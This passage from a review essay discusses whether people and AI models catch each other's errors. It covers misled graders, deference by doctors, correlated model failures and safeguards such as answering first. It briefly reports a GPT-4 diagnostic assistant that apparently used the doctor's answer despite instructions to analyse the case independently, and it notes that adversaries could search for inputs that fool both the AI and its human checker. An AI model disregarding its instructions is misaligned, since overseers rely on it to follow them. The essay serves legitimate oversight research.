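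This nearly meets the tests for fixation. The answers were the same in both conditions, the grader could judge them correctly, and nearly all the new errors were in the direction the notes suggested. But the notes were false where the requirement was absent, and they labelled the tempting shortcut, such as walking, as the mistake to look for when it was the right choice. A person with the same notes might have followed them too, so the grader may only have been following bad instructions.

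Either way, whoever writes the notes can decide what a checker finds, and ordinary tests may not reveal the error. Li and colleagues would have missed it if they had checked the grader only on questions where the requirement applied.

A person's answer can also influence a model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a diagnostic assistant on GPT-4 and told it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. In the transcripts, the model appeared to use the doctor's answer anyway when it was in the same message as the case. The researchers noticed this only after the trial had begun, so the evidence is exploratory, but it casts doubt on the value of telling a model to ignore information in its prompt.

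### Would people and models catch each other's mistakes?

The best argument for having both people and models check work is that they sometimes make opposite mistakes. In Fascendini and colleagues' study, models often saw tricks that weren't there, while people missed real ones. If their errors were independent, a person and a model would both be wrong on only about 7% of the original riddles and 10% of the altered ones.

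However, one would be right and the other wrong on about half the riddles. A pair that answered separately would learn which riddles to recheck, but would still have to decide who was right. Their errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, since some riddles are probably harder for everyone.

SaliTrap shows that the assumption of independence can fail badly, at least between models. If the 12 models had failed independently at their overall rates, all of them would have failed on about 16 of the 1,145 items. They all failed on 207. Some items were much harder than others, and an opponent would look for items like these, so adding a second model may give much less protection than the two models' separate scores suggest. People might catch many of these impossible plans, but Wu and colleagues do not report a human score.

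Deference can remove the advantage of a second opinion even when the two reviewers would have made different mistakes. A doctor who abandons a right answer after seeing the AI's wrong one no longer provides an independent check. Doctors also often make the opposite mistake and reject a correct answer from the AI. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors who were wrong at first did this 36% of the time.

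This may help explain why teams often do no better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several trials in which doctors with AI outperformed doctors without it but did not reliably outperform the AI. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors with AI averaged 82% or 85%, depending on whether the doctor or the AI went first. The AI's score when working alone is reported as between 87% and 90% in different parts of the paper. The difference between the teams and the AI alone was not statistically significant.

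Those trials used ordinary cases, so they measure what a reviewer adds when the AI is usually right. They do not show whether a person would help against inputs chosen to mislead the AI. An opponent would have to fool both the AI and the person checking it, which should be harder if their weaknesses differ. But an opponent who knows about the check can search for inputs that fool both, and wrong answers with convincing sources are an obvious place to look. No study has tested pairs of people and models against such a search.

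### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

One common proposal is for reviewers to record their own answer before they see the AI's. Experts in studies by Chanda et al. and Rosbach et al. did this and still gave up right answers, so recording an answer first is not enough on its own.

Everett and colleagues compared the two orders directly in a trial of 70 doctors. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but doctors who saw the AI's view first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial didn't test whether answering first protects doctors when the advice is wrong. Until someone compares both orders using the same deliberate errors, the main proven benefit of answering first is that it leaves a record of disagreement, which a third person can examine.

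Showing reviewers reasons or sources has less support than its popularity might suggest. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In Chanda and colleagues' study, sources that seemed supportive were associated with better decisions when the AI was right and worse decisions when it was wrong. Sources would help more if reviewers could reliably tell whether they actually support the answer.

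When Guo and colleagues gave two models a fresh context by deleting their earlier reasoning, the models repeated their wrong answers much less often but didn't find significantly more right ones. A fresh context also doesn't remove any lure in the problem itself. It may be more useful for a model that checks someone else's work, because the model can give its own answer before seeing that person's. The assistant that seemed to use the doctor's answer despite its instructions gives a reason to try this, but doesn't prove that it would improve the final decision.

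Giving a grader neutral instructions worked very well in Li and colleagues' study, though they tested it on one model with short answers that were easy to mark. But a checker that isn't told about a particular trap may miss it, just as radiologists missed lesions they weren't looking for. Hults and colleagues suggest adding reviewers with different expectations or goals. For example, one reviewer could look for a known problem while another reads the case without being told about it. This is a sensible inference from the evidence, but the studies they review do not test it.

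Matched pairs are the best-supported way to find weaknesses in a checker. They exposed the misled grader and the prompts that only made models more suspicious. Organisations could test human reviewers the same way by occasionally mixing in cases with known answers, half with a planted error and half without. Reviewers who know about such tests might become more alert, since people who expect something unusual tend to look for it, but they might also raise more false alarms, which the matching error-free cases would reveal.
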